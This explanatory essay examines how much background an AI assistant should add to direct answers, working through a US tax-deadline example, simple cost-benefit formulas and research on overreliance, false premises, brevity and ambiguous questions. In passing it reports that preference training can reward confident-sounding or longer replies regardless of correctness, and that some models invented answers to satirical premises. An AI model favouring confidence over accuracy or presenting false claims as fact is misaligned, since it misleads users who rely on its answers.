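# How much background an AI assistant should add to a direct answer

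## What can be added to an answer, and what each addition costs

An AI assistant can answer a factual question with the fact alone or add conditions, reasons, warnings and sources. Developers decide much of this in advance through training and written rules for their models, and users decide some of it by asking for more or less. Additions can keep a true answer from misleading the reader, but they can also make the answer harder to find or make a false one more convincing.

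Suppose someone asks, "When is my tax return due?", and the assistant replies "15 April". That is right for most individuals in the United States. The IRS, the US federal tax agency, gives 15 April 2026 as the date for people who file by the calendar year. But the answer depends on facts the asker didn't mention. It is right only if they are filing in the United States and their tax year is the calendar year. People whose tax year ends on another date must file by the 15th day of the fourth month after it ends, so a tax year ending on 30 June has a 15 October deadline. The date can also vary from year to year, because a deadline that falls on a weekend or legal holiday moves to the next business day.

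Anyone who can't file in time can get an extension to 15 October, but it's easy to miss that the extension covers only the paperwork. The tax is still due on 15 April, as the IRS's *If you need more time to file, request an extension* (2026) reminded taxpayers the day before the deadline. Americans who live and work abroad get until 15 June to file without asking, but they also owe interest on any tax they pay after 15 April.

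People take tax questions to chatbots, including the government's own. The IRS began using automated chatbots in December 2021, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The Trusted Professional, an accountancy publication, reported the audit's warning that inaccurate or incomplete replies could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. An answer of "15 April" can be accurate but incomplete if it leaves out something a particular taxpayer needed.

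### The kinds of background

A direct answer, such as "15 April", is the shortest reply that states what the person asked for. Anything the assistant adds is background, which comes in several kinds.

| Kind of background | What it contains | Added to "15 April" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumption | Which reading of the question, or which facts about the user, the answer depends on | "…if you file in the US for a calendar year." |
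| Caveat | A condition or exception under which the answer fails or is risky to act on | "An extension gives you more time to file, not more time to pay." |
| Disclaimer | A general warning that does not depend on the particular answer | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Uncertainty statement | How likely the assistant thinks its answer is to be right | "I'm about 95% sure." |
| Explanation | Reasons or steps in support of the answer | "Returns fall due on the 15th of the fourth month after the tax year ends." |
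| Source | Where the reader can check | "See the IRS page on when to file." |
| Framing | Context for how to take the answer | "The date is less final than it sounds, since you can ask for six more months to file." |

These categories overlap slightly. "Assuming you live in the US" is an assumption and "unless you live abroad" is a caveat, but they carry nearly the same information. Caveats and disclaimers are easier to tell apart, because a caveat gives the reader something to check about this particular answer, while a disclaimer could appear unchanged under any reply.

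The amount of background in an answer is also different from its word count. "Good question! The date by which you will need to have your tax return filed is the fifteenth of April, so be sure to get it in by then" has 29 words and no background, while "15 April, for US calendar-year filers" states two assumptions in six words. If a user asks for the deadlines of ten countries, the list of ten dates is all direct answer. An instruction to "keep it short" therefore doesn't control background, because the assistant may cut the one caveat that mattered and keep the pleasantries.

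### Relying too much and too little

Background matters mostly because it affects what readers do with the answer. Overreliance means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that both are behaviors, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person can distrust an assistant and still accept its answer to save time.

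Overreliance gets most of the attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that underreliance can do as much harm, and that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even where the model is far more accurate than people are. The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Someone who accepts every answer from a highly accurate assistant will do well on average but doesn't meet this standard, because they are only complying and will also accept the assistant's mistakes.

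A single addition can reduce overreliance and increase underreliance at the same time. Many additions don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and only make the reader warier of both.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this with 400 online participants. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and guessed the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice in roughly equal amounts. One group saw the advice with a recommended answer and an explanation. Another saw the same advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted in red and pink to signal uncertainty.

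On the logic questions, people followed advice that could not help them 56% of the time without the highlighting and 38% of the time with it. The rate at which they rejected helpful advice rose from 34% to 48%, but with groups of this size, that rise could be chance. On the jar questions, highlighting raised the rejection of helpful estimates from 53% to 70%, a statistically significant change, when only people who moved almost all the way to the assistant's number were counted as having relied on it.

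The pattern did not always hold. In a third group, which saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, both kinds of error fell on the logic questions, though the jars showed no comparable gain. Bo and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may be hard to avoid and that designers should decide which error matters more in their setting. That is fairly easy for the tax date, because a reader who believes a wrong date may have to pay a penalty, while one who doubts a correct "15 April" loses only a few minutes looking it up.

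### A rule for a single addition

The amount of background an assistant adds by default is a poor guide to how much helps the reader, because much of that background comes from preference training. In the usual method, judges (people, or models standing in for them) compare replies to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply, and developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. The assistant can therefore pick up whatever sways the judges, whether or not it helps a reader. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work suggesting that human raters often prefer confident-sounding replies regardless of correctness and that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Replies can also score higher simply because they are longer, a fault that researchers call length bias.

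A better guide looks at what the reader does next. An addition is worth including when

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the addition changes what a reader does, *b* is the benefit of that change, and *c* is the cost of reading it. The two sides fall on different people. Everyone who gets the reply pays *c*, and only the few whose plans change collect *b*.

One possible caveat is that an extension to file a tax return is not an extension to pay. Fox News' *Tax extension filers beware* reports that roughly 20 million Americans file for extensions each year, and CPA Practice Advisor reported that the IRS expected about 164 million individual returns in 2026, so around 12% of filers seek one. If we guess that one in ten of those people owes tax, wrongly believes the extension covers payment, and would pay on time if told, then *p* is about 1.2%.

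To estimate the benefit, suppose such a person owes $2,000 and pays it on 15 October. The IRS charges a late-payment penalty of half a percent for each month or part of a month, which comes to $60 over six months. It also charges interest, compounded daily. The *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) sets the rate on underpaid tax at 7% a year from October 2026, and if it stays there, the interest adds about $71. So *b* is roughly $131, ignoring what the $2,000 might have earned in the meantime. Multiplying this by 1.2% gives an expected benefit of about $1.57 per reader.

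The caveat takes perhaps four seconds to read, so for someone who values their time at $30 an hour, *c* is a little over three cents. The caveat is easily worth adding, and still would be if the chance were one in a hundred instead of one in ten. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the decision usually depends on *p*. The same caveat would waste the time of someone who has already filed.

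People seem to follow something close to this rule in conversation. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), participants imagined situations such as working in a café that has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay when a customer asks for iced tea. The most common kind of reply offered only the best substitute, here the iced coffee. A second experiment kept the question and the available items fixed but changed the asker's purpose. In one of its scenarios, described in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins), someone asks for a blanket, either for a sleepover or to pack a large mirror. A sleeping bag is the useful thing to mention for the sleepover, and bubble wrap for the mirror. Participants changed what they offered to suit the purpose. Only 3% of their replies listed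 everything available, and 8% offered nothing beyond the "no". GPT-3, a model now several generations old, listed everything in 42% of its replies when given no example. One worked example with the reasoning spelled out reduced that to 9%.

The formal model behind this research has the same structure as the rule. A reply earns credit for how much it improves the asker's decision, plus a little for how much it tells them about the world, and loses credit for each item it mentions. In a simplified version from Linglib, an online library of formal models of language, offering the iced coffee is worth 5.56 to the customer before deductions, and reciting the whole list is worth 7.13. Each item subtracts about one point, so the list loses about three points and the coffee about one, which leaves the coffee with the higher score.

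### Two costs the rule leaves out

At three cents a sentence, the tax caveat would be worth including even if it helped only one reader in 4,000. Many other sentences can meet that standard. For example, special rules apply to people in combat zones, in disaster areas and abroad, and each rule might be worth a sentence on its own. But a reply that included them all would be a page long, and most people would skim it.

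The rule goes wrong here because it values each addition separately, although additions distract from each other. If a sentence about combat zones makes readers 5 percentage points less likely to take in the caveat about payment, it reduces that caveat's value by about eight cents, more than twice the value of the time spent reading the sentence. The iced-tea model misses this too, since it subtracts the same amount for the third item as for the first. Something similar can happen across replies. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing without cause. Their participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, which was too short a time for alarm fatigue to show.

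An addition can also make users trust an answer more without making it more reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that large language models write fluent explanations and that fluency makes advice seem more credible. In a large controlled experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations on their own made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Asking users which replies they like won't reveal this problem, because measures that make people stop and think can reduce overreliance yet get worse ratings from the people they help, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026).

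The rule's *b* can be negative. Suppose an explanation only persuades readers to accept the date without checking it. Each reader it persuades saves five minutes, worth $2.50 at the same hourly rate. But if the date is wrong and the reader files a few days late, the IRS usually charges a penalty of 5% of the tax owed for each month or part of a month, or about $100 on $2,000. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if the assistant gets more than one in 40 such dates wrong.

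## When a short answer misleads or is more often wrong

Leaving out background can do as much harm as adding a persuasive explanation. Suppose a taxpayer with an extension asks, "When is my return due now?", and the assistant replies, "15 October". The answer is correct, but a taxpayer who believes the extension also covers payment will take it as confirmation and wait until October to pay.

In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how this happens. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should be "as informative as is required for the current purposes of the exchange", and no more. Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxim, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The taxpayer reasons that the assistant would have mentioned a catch about payment if there were one.

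### From a maxim to a procedure

Grice did not explain how a speaker works out what the exchange requires. People do this without much thought, but the researchers who built early systems for querying databases in plain English had to spell out how to do it.

A correct short answer can mislead when the question rests on a mistake. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), Jerrold Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, imagined a user who asks a typical system which students got an F in a certain course in spring 1977. The system returns nothing. The user asks whether anyone failed ("No"), then how many people passed ("Zero"), and finally whether the course ran that term ("No"). Kaplan called this stonewalling, even though every answer was correct.

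He traced the problem to the assumptions behind a question. A question presupposes a claim if every direct answer implies it, and presumes a claim if all but one do. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because "yes" implies it and "no" doesn't. If Sandy never took them, "no" is correct but leaves the asker thinking that Sandy failed.

CO-OP, Kaplan's system, checked for such mistakes whenever a search returned nothing. It treated "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" as a chain of linked sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. It then ran each connected piece of the chain as a separate query, such as "linguistics courses" or "students that got Fs". If the database held no linguistics courses, CO-OP answered "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None". That correction also answers the question, since nobody can get an F in a course that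 doesn't exist. Kaplan returned to the subject in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

The check runs only when the search finds nothing, so it would miss a question like "When is my return due now?", which has a good answer.

*Preventing False Inferences*, a 1984 paper by Aravind Joshi, Bonnie Webber and Ralph Weischedel, examines cases like this, where the question gives no sign that the asker has anything wrong. It starts from a rule in Joshi's earlier work that a speaker whose words may lead the listener to infer something false must add enough to block that inference. For example, a helpful colleague who is asked "Is Sam an associate professor?" replies, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." Most associate professors have tenure, so a listener who hears only "yes" will assume that Sam does too.

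A short answer usually misleads by putting something in a category when most members of that category have a property it lacks. For example, an extended deadline usually means more time for everything due that day, but a tax extension gives people more time to file their return without giving them more time to pay.

Joshi and colleagues applied the same rule to requests for help. A student asks, late in the term, "Can I drop the course?" The correct answer is "no", but people expect an expert to consider their goals, so the student will conclude from that alone that nothing can be done. A better reply adds that the student can take an incomplete and ask for more time to finish the work.

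The expert's reply therefore depends on what would get the person to their goal. If dropping the course works and nothing else does, the expert says yes and adds that it is the only way. If it works but something else works better, the expert says yes and names the better option. If it doesn't work, the expert says no and names something that would, or says that nothing would.

### The procedure on a tax question

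These rules can be combined and applied to the question "I have an extension, so I can pay in October, right?"

1. Find the direct answer and the facts it depends on. The answer is "no". The tax is due on 15 April with or without an extension, and paying late costs extra.
2. Check what the question takes for granted. The asker has an extension and presumably owes tax, which may both be true. But the word "so" assumes that the extension covers payment, which is false. A bare "no" rejects the conclusion without showing where the reasoning failed, and the asker might decide that the IRS never granted the extension. The reply should add that the extension covers filing only.
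3. Work out the goal and what would achieve it. The asker probably wants to settle the tax without extra charges. In March they still can, by paying what they expect to owe by 15 April and filing later, so the reply is "no, but". By June the interest has already started and it is too late to avoid it.
4. Read the draft for new false inferences. A taxpayer who hears in June that the deadline has passed might think that waiting until October will make no further difference. On a debt of $2,000, at the rates used earlier, each month adds about $22. The reply should tell them to pay now.
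5. Stop at the facts already in use. The special rules for combat zones and disaster areas played no part in finding the answer, so they stay out.

In June the answer would be: "No. The extension covers filing, not payment, so your tax was due on 15 April. Penalties and interest are adding up, so pay as soon as you can." Every sentence in this 28-word answer helps prevent a mistake this asker could plausibly make.

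Joshi and colleagues proposed the limit in the last step because nobody can anticipate every conclusion a listener might draw. A speaker should block only the false inferences they can recognize from the facts they used to find the direct answer. This keeps the reply from listing too many exceptions, but it makes the reply depend on what the speaker happened to look up. To answer "When is my return due now?", an assistant needs only the filing date. If it looks up nothing else, it won't find the payment rule, and the taxpayer will get the misleading "15 October". A modern assistant that searches the web is more likely to find it, because a page about extensions will often give both rules.

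### How often questions rest on a mistake

Questions like the taxpayer's are common. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of questions collected from online forums where people go for information. The models of the time were moderately good at identifying a question's presuppositions but struggled to judge whether they were true, largely because they had trouble finding the right evidence.

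Chatbots now catch many false premises, at least when the falsehood is already in the news. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the error. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods overall and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They tend to be short, but they may also come from different models, so the test can't show whether brevity caused the worse results.

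Subtler false premises are harder for models to handle. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports results from the second edition of a benchmark run by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, were better than other models at rejecting a false claim that a user put to them directly, but they had no statistical advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the difference from NPR's results could be due to progress.

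Assistants are less likely to correct a user who sounds confident. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the benchmark's first edition, tested 17 models on the same kinds of false claim in different tones, from "Could it be true that…" to "I firmly believe that…". Ten of the models did significantly worse when the user sounded sure, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. The taxpayer's "so I can pay in October, right?" invites agreement in much the same way.

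### Missing context in news answers

An answer can be true but misleading even when the question contains no mistakes. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, measured this separately from accuracy in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 replies that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. To rate context, they judged whether a reply gave a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant viewpoints, to be complete and not misleading.

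They found significant problems with context in 14% of replies, compared with 20% for accuracy and 31% for sourcing. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. Both counts were correct, but the reply left out that its source had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

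Copilot had significant context problems in 23% of its replies, while the other three assistants had them in about 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. That is plausible, but the four products differ in many other ways. The journalists also found significant problems of any kind about as often in Copilot's replies (37%) as in ChatGPT's (36%).

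Extra length didn't guarantee context either. Germany's Deutsche Welle found ChatGPT's long, well-organized replies convincing at first, and noticed the factual errors and missing nuance only on closer inspection. Copilot's answers were short but could still include irrelevant details. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, it gave no information about the calculation but mentioned that Brexit had helped Britain avoid some of them.

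The share of replies with a significant problem varied widely with the type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, it was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which a single number fully answers, and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which no single word could fully answer.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same problem in other audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so subtly gave legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

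### Whether brevity itself causes mistakes

Telling an assistant to be brief may also make its direct answers wrong more often. The best-known evidence comes from the first edition of Phare, for which Le Jeune and colleagues based questions on satirical articles and posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

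The test had 876 items in English, French and Spanish. About half came with an instruction to be brief, such as "in a few words", and the rest with a neutral instruction or none. Three of the 17 models being tested also served as judges, voting on whether each reply had presented the satire as fact. The researchers checked a sample of the votes by hand.

The instruction to be brief made 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, significantly worse at resisting the satire, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

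*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own post on the results, suggests that the models had too little room, because a good rebuttal takes more words than a made-up answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because "That never happened" is as short as most made-up answers, and the voting models had instructions to accept any reply that didn't go along with the satire, even a statement that the answering model knew of no such event. A request for a few words may also imply that a simple answer exists, which would push a model towards supplying one.

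The 20% is also the largest drop for any model on a narrow kind of question, those drawn from satire. The effect on a plain request for a filing date could be much smaller.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, seem at first to find the opposite. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and told the models to be as concise as possible. Any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose. On average, the verbose replies scored 12 points lower on recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. The gap is more striking because recall favours long replies, which have more chances to include the right words.

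Few of the extra words were useful background. Some models repeated the question or listed several possible answers, one of which might be right. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one replied, "It is very large." Zhang and colleagues call this verbosity compensation and compare it to people hesitating when they are unsure. The models' measured uncertainty rose with the length of the reply. The researchers suggest that when no informative word stands out as the likely first word of an answer, a model picks a safe opening and then has to keep going to finish the sentence.

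If so, wordiness is a symptom of not knowing the answer, and wordy replies can be less accurate than short ones even if length does no harm. Suppose a model gets 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. It is right on 90% of the easy ones and wordy on 10% of them. It is right on 40% of the hard ones and wordy on 60% of them. Within each group, short and wordy replies are equally likely to be right. Yet overall, 82% of the short replies will be right and only 54% of the wordy ones, because most of the wordy replies answer hard questions.

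This also explains how both findings can be true. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same instruction and compared the replies, while Phare changed the instruction. Replies that happen to be short are more often right, but telling a model to be brief can make it wrong more often. Editing a rambling answer down to "15 April" would remove a sign of doubt without correcting the date.

It is better to use the rambling as a signal. Zhang and colleagues sent each question to a small model, Mistral 7B, and passed it to GPT-4o if the first reply was verbose. With this method, 16% of the final replies were verbose, compared with 29% when GPT-4o answered every question. But length is only a rough signal. On one set of questions, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose replies scored nine points higher than its concise ones.

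### Reasoning that the reader doesn't see

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so anything it writes before the answer can serve as working. For example, finding the filing deadline for a tax year that ends on 30 June means counting four months on: July, August, September, October. A model that must reply with the date alone has to reach "October" without writing the steps. A reasoning model can count the months in hidden text and then reply "15 October", so in principle a developer can shorten the reply without removing the steps that produce it.

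There is still little evidence for this. The first edition of Phare left out reasoning models. In the second, they did better at rejecting claims that users stated outright, but Berenstein cautions that changes in training may account for some of their gains. Reasoning models did no better on subtle false premises, which suggests that a model with room to check a premise won't necessarily check it. A model could use its hidden text to work out the October deadline without checking whether the extension covers payment.

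Longer reasoning isn't always better, either. Zhang and colleagues also asked two models to write out their reasoning in steps of no more than ten tokens. Replies that exceeded this limit scored 11 to 25 points lower than those that kept to it, probably again because the models produced more rambling text when they were uncertain.

A direct test would be to give reasoning models Phare's satirical questions with and without an instruction to be brief, without limiting their hidden reasoning in either case. Berenstein reports no such comparison. If accuracy didn't fall, developers could ask for short replies with less risk of errors. But the reply could still mislead. If a model works out in its hidden reasoning that the tax was due in April but replies only "15 October", the taxpayer will still pay six months late.

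## When a question has more than one reading

The answer to "When is my tax return due?" is 15 April for most people in the United States and 31 January for most people who file online in the United Kingdom. Either answer fits the question, and an assistant can't work out which country the user files in through hidden reasoning, however long. The assistant can respond in four ways.

| Choice | Reply | How it can fail |
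|---|---|---|
| Assume silently | "15 April." | The reader files elsewhere and can't tell that the date is wrong for them |
| Assume and say so | "In the US, 15 April." | The reader skips the condition |
| Answer for each reading | "15 April in the US; 31 January online in the UK; …" | The list leaves out the reader's country, or grows too long to read |
| Ask | "Which country do you file in?" | Most users wait for an answer that a guess would have got right |

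Which one is best depends mostly on how often a guess would be wrong and whether the reader would notice.

### How common the problem is

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to factual questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two. For example, the question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could be answered with 4 November 2001, when the film premiered in London, or 16 November, when it reached cinemas. The workers often noticed the second reading only after they had read about the subject, so an assistant that looks only at the wording will miss it too.

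Many differences between readings hardly matter. For example, one season of a television series had 25 or 26 episodes, depending on whether a bonus episode counts. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes that an assistant should ask only when the user's reply would change the result, which is a much stricter test than whether the question has two readings.

In questions meant for chatbots, missing facts are far more common than double meanings. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test models. GPT-4o marked 18% as incomplete but only 2% as strictly ambiguous, like "What is a transformer?"

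The researchers then gave judges the missing facts, written as short exchanges. "Is coffee good for you?" might come with the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". The judges, both people and models, compared pairs of answers with and without seeing this context.

Without context about the asker, the model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When given the asker's situation, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the answers were the same. The human judges preferred Gemini by eight to ten points in both cases. They preferred GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when both models had written new answers using the asker's situation. They compared answers to only 100 questions for each pair of models, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that knowing the situation helps mainly because the assistant can then write a different answer.

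An assistant that assumes one reading without saying so also tends to fail the same groups of users each time. A model judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as most relevant to Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users, though its ratings on income agreed only weakly with human ratings.

### How an early assumption spoils later replies

When a question is ambiguous, models have mostly assumed one reading without saying so. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, put 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA* to ten models, all of them now old. The models almost always answered, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when the researchers told them to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of this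 apparent recognition may just be a tendency to say "ambiguous". Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answering over asking.

The damage can last beyond the first reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions, such as maths problems and requests for code, into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

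Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. The models tended to answer before they had the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the real values. Rewording the instruction as pieces doesn't explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message did about 95% as well as with the original.

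On the maths and coding tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Waiting may not explain the whole gap, because an attempt on the first turn falls within the first fifth only if the conversation has at least five turns, and problems that take more turns are probably harder.

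Newer models still have some of this trouble. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that performance dropped by up to about 30% when users also changed their requests during the conversation, in tests that included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that access to documents doesn't remove the problem either, although at least one model it tested kept nearly all of its performance. Training could fix much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trained five small models, describes failures caused by missing information as largely fixable.

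A British user who is told that the tax filing deadline is 15 April might next ask about the penalty for filing late. If the assistant still assumes the user is in the US, it will quote the IRS penalty, and the user will have two wrong answers that seem to confirm each other.

### What each choice costs

To compare the choices with made-up figures, suppose 20% of the people who ask the tax question file outside the US, and each of them loses 60 minutes if given the wrong date. Correcting the assistant or answering a clarifying question takes half a minute. Reading the words "in the US" takes 0.05 minutes, or three seconds.

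Answering "15 April" without stating the assumption takes up an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of people's time. With "In the US, 15 April", everyone spends 0.05 minutes reading the condition and 20% spend half a minute correcting it, for an average of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15 minutes. Asking first takes everyone 0.5 minutes. Stating the assumption takes less time than asking because only the people it doesn't fit have to reply.

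This holds only if people read the condition. Those who skip it are no better off than with a silent assumption, so if a share *s* of readers skip it, the average cost is

12*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*)

When 30% skip it, the time lost is about 3.7 minutes, more than seven times the time lost by asking. Asking loses less time once about 3% skip it.

An assumption therefore belongs right next to the answer, preferably before it. Someone who reads "In the US, 15 April" sees the condition before the date. If the condition came at the end of a paragraph about extensions, more than 3% of readers could easily miss it. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to people's information needs, similarly marks down replies that default to US rules when the user hasn't mentioned the US, unless they state that assumption "explicitly and prominently".

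There isn't room next to the answer for every assumption. With these figures, stating an assumption saves 59.5 minutes for each reader it doesn't fit and takes 0.05 minutes of every reader's time, so it is worth stating if it would be wrong for more than about one reader in 1,200. The assumption about the country easily meets that threshold, but the assumption that the tax year ends in December might not, since few individuals use a different year-end.

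Answering for a second country can also save time. Suppose 5% of askers file in the UK. Adding the British date takes everyone another 0.05 minutes to read and saves those 5% a half-minute correction, which averages 0.025 minutes across all askers. So the date isn't worth adding if everyone reads "in the US". But if 30% would miss those words and would still see a second date, adding it saves about 0.9 minutes.

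Answering every reading of a question becomes impractical when there are too many, and people seem to recognize this. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's preference was unclear, participants tended to list all the drinks if there were few, and were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if there were more. Similarly, an assistant can give both dates if it has narrowed the tax question down to two countries, but a list of dates for every country wouldn't be useful.

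### When asking is worth the interruption

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this kind of comparison into a procedure. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it then imagines the possible replies and estimates how well it could do after each one. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = expected value of acting after the reply − value of acting now

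and the model asks only if this is more than the question costs the user. In tests that ranged from guessing animals to diagnosing illnesses, the method matched or beat the best-tuned simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

With the tax figures, acting on an unstated assumption loses 12 minutes. Asking the user first avoids that loss, and the question takes only half a minute to answer.

But this leaves out the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include it by comparing asking a question with giving an answer that the user can correct. If the assistant states its assumption, answering takes only 0.15 minutes, corrections included, which is less than the half minute a question takes. In their tests with one small model, their method asked fewer questions once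 simulated users could correct it, while the other methods asked more.

The simulated users knew what they had meant and corrected any answer that missed it. A British reader who gets only "15 April" may not realise that anything is wrong. An assistant can rely on readers to correct it only if its reply makes clear which reading it assumed.

Asking makes more sense when a correction would come too late, for example if the assistant is about to file the user's return. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared minor mistakes, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, with serious ones, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated themselves more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, but only by about four points on a 100-point scale. Having two possible cabinets or doors instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points. People seem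 to respond more to uncertainty than to the consequences of a mistake, so their habits may be a poor model for an assistant that acts on its own.

More reasoning time doesn't seem to make models ask more clarifying questions, either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at any reasoning setting above low, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. The models appeared to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers.

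### How clarifying questions go wrong

A clarifying question helps only if it gets the missing fact. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, describes models that notice a problem but ask only "Can you provide more details?" Others ask about the wrong thing, a failure that *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also reports. An assistant that asks whether the taxpayer is self-employed, but not which country they file in, takes half a minute of the user's time and still has to guess the country.

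A model can also treat a question as ambiguous when it only lacks the answer. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a model whose guesses vary for this reason sometimes invents a second reading to explain the variation. If it lacks a small country's tax filing date, asking what kind of taxpayer the user is won't help. It should look up the date or tell the user that it doesn't have it.

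Even a good question from an assistant can make people less careful with its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with their requirements listed on the screen. Half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Some of the assistant's replies broke a requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

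People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They accepted more of the flawed replies unchanged (52% compared with 39%) and more of the correct replies (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general. They accepted 60% of flawed replies when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A taxpayer who has just told the assistant "the US" may be especially unlikely to check the date that follows.

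For the tax question, this adds little to the time lost by asking. If the assistant still gets one date in 100 wrong after learning the country, and 13% more users accept the mistake, the added time is 0.01 × 0.13 × 60, or about 0.08 minutes. It would matter more for an assistant that made more mistakes.

### Using what the assistant already knows

An assistant can avoid the question if it already knows where the user files taxes. The user's language is weak evidence of this. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions whose expected answers vary with the language, but someone who writes in Spanish may file in Texas. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns against inferring a user's legal system from their language. For subjects such as tax, it recommends asking for the location or briefly noting where the answer applies.

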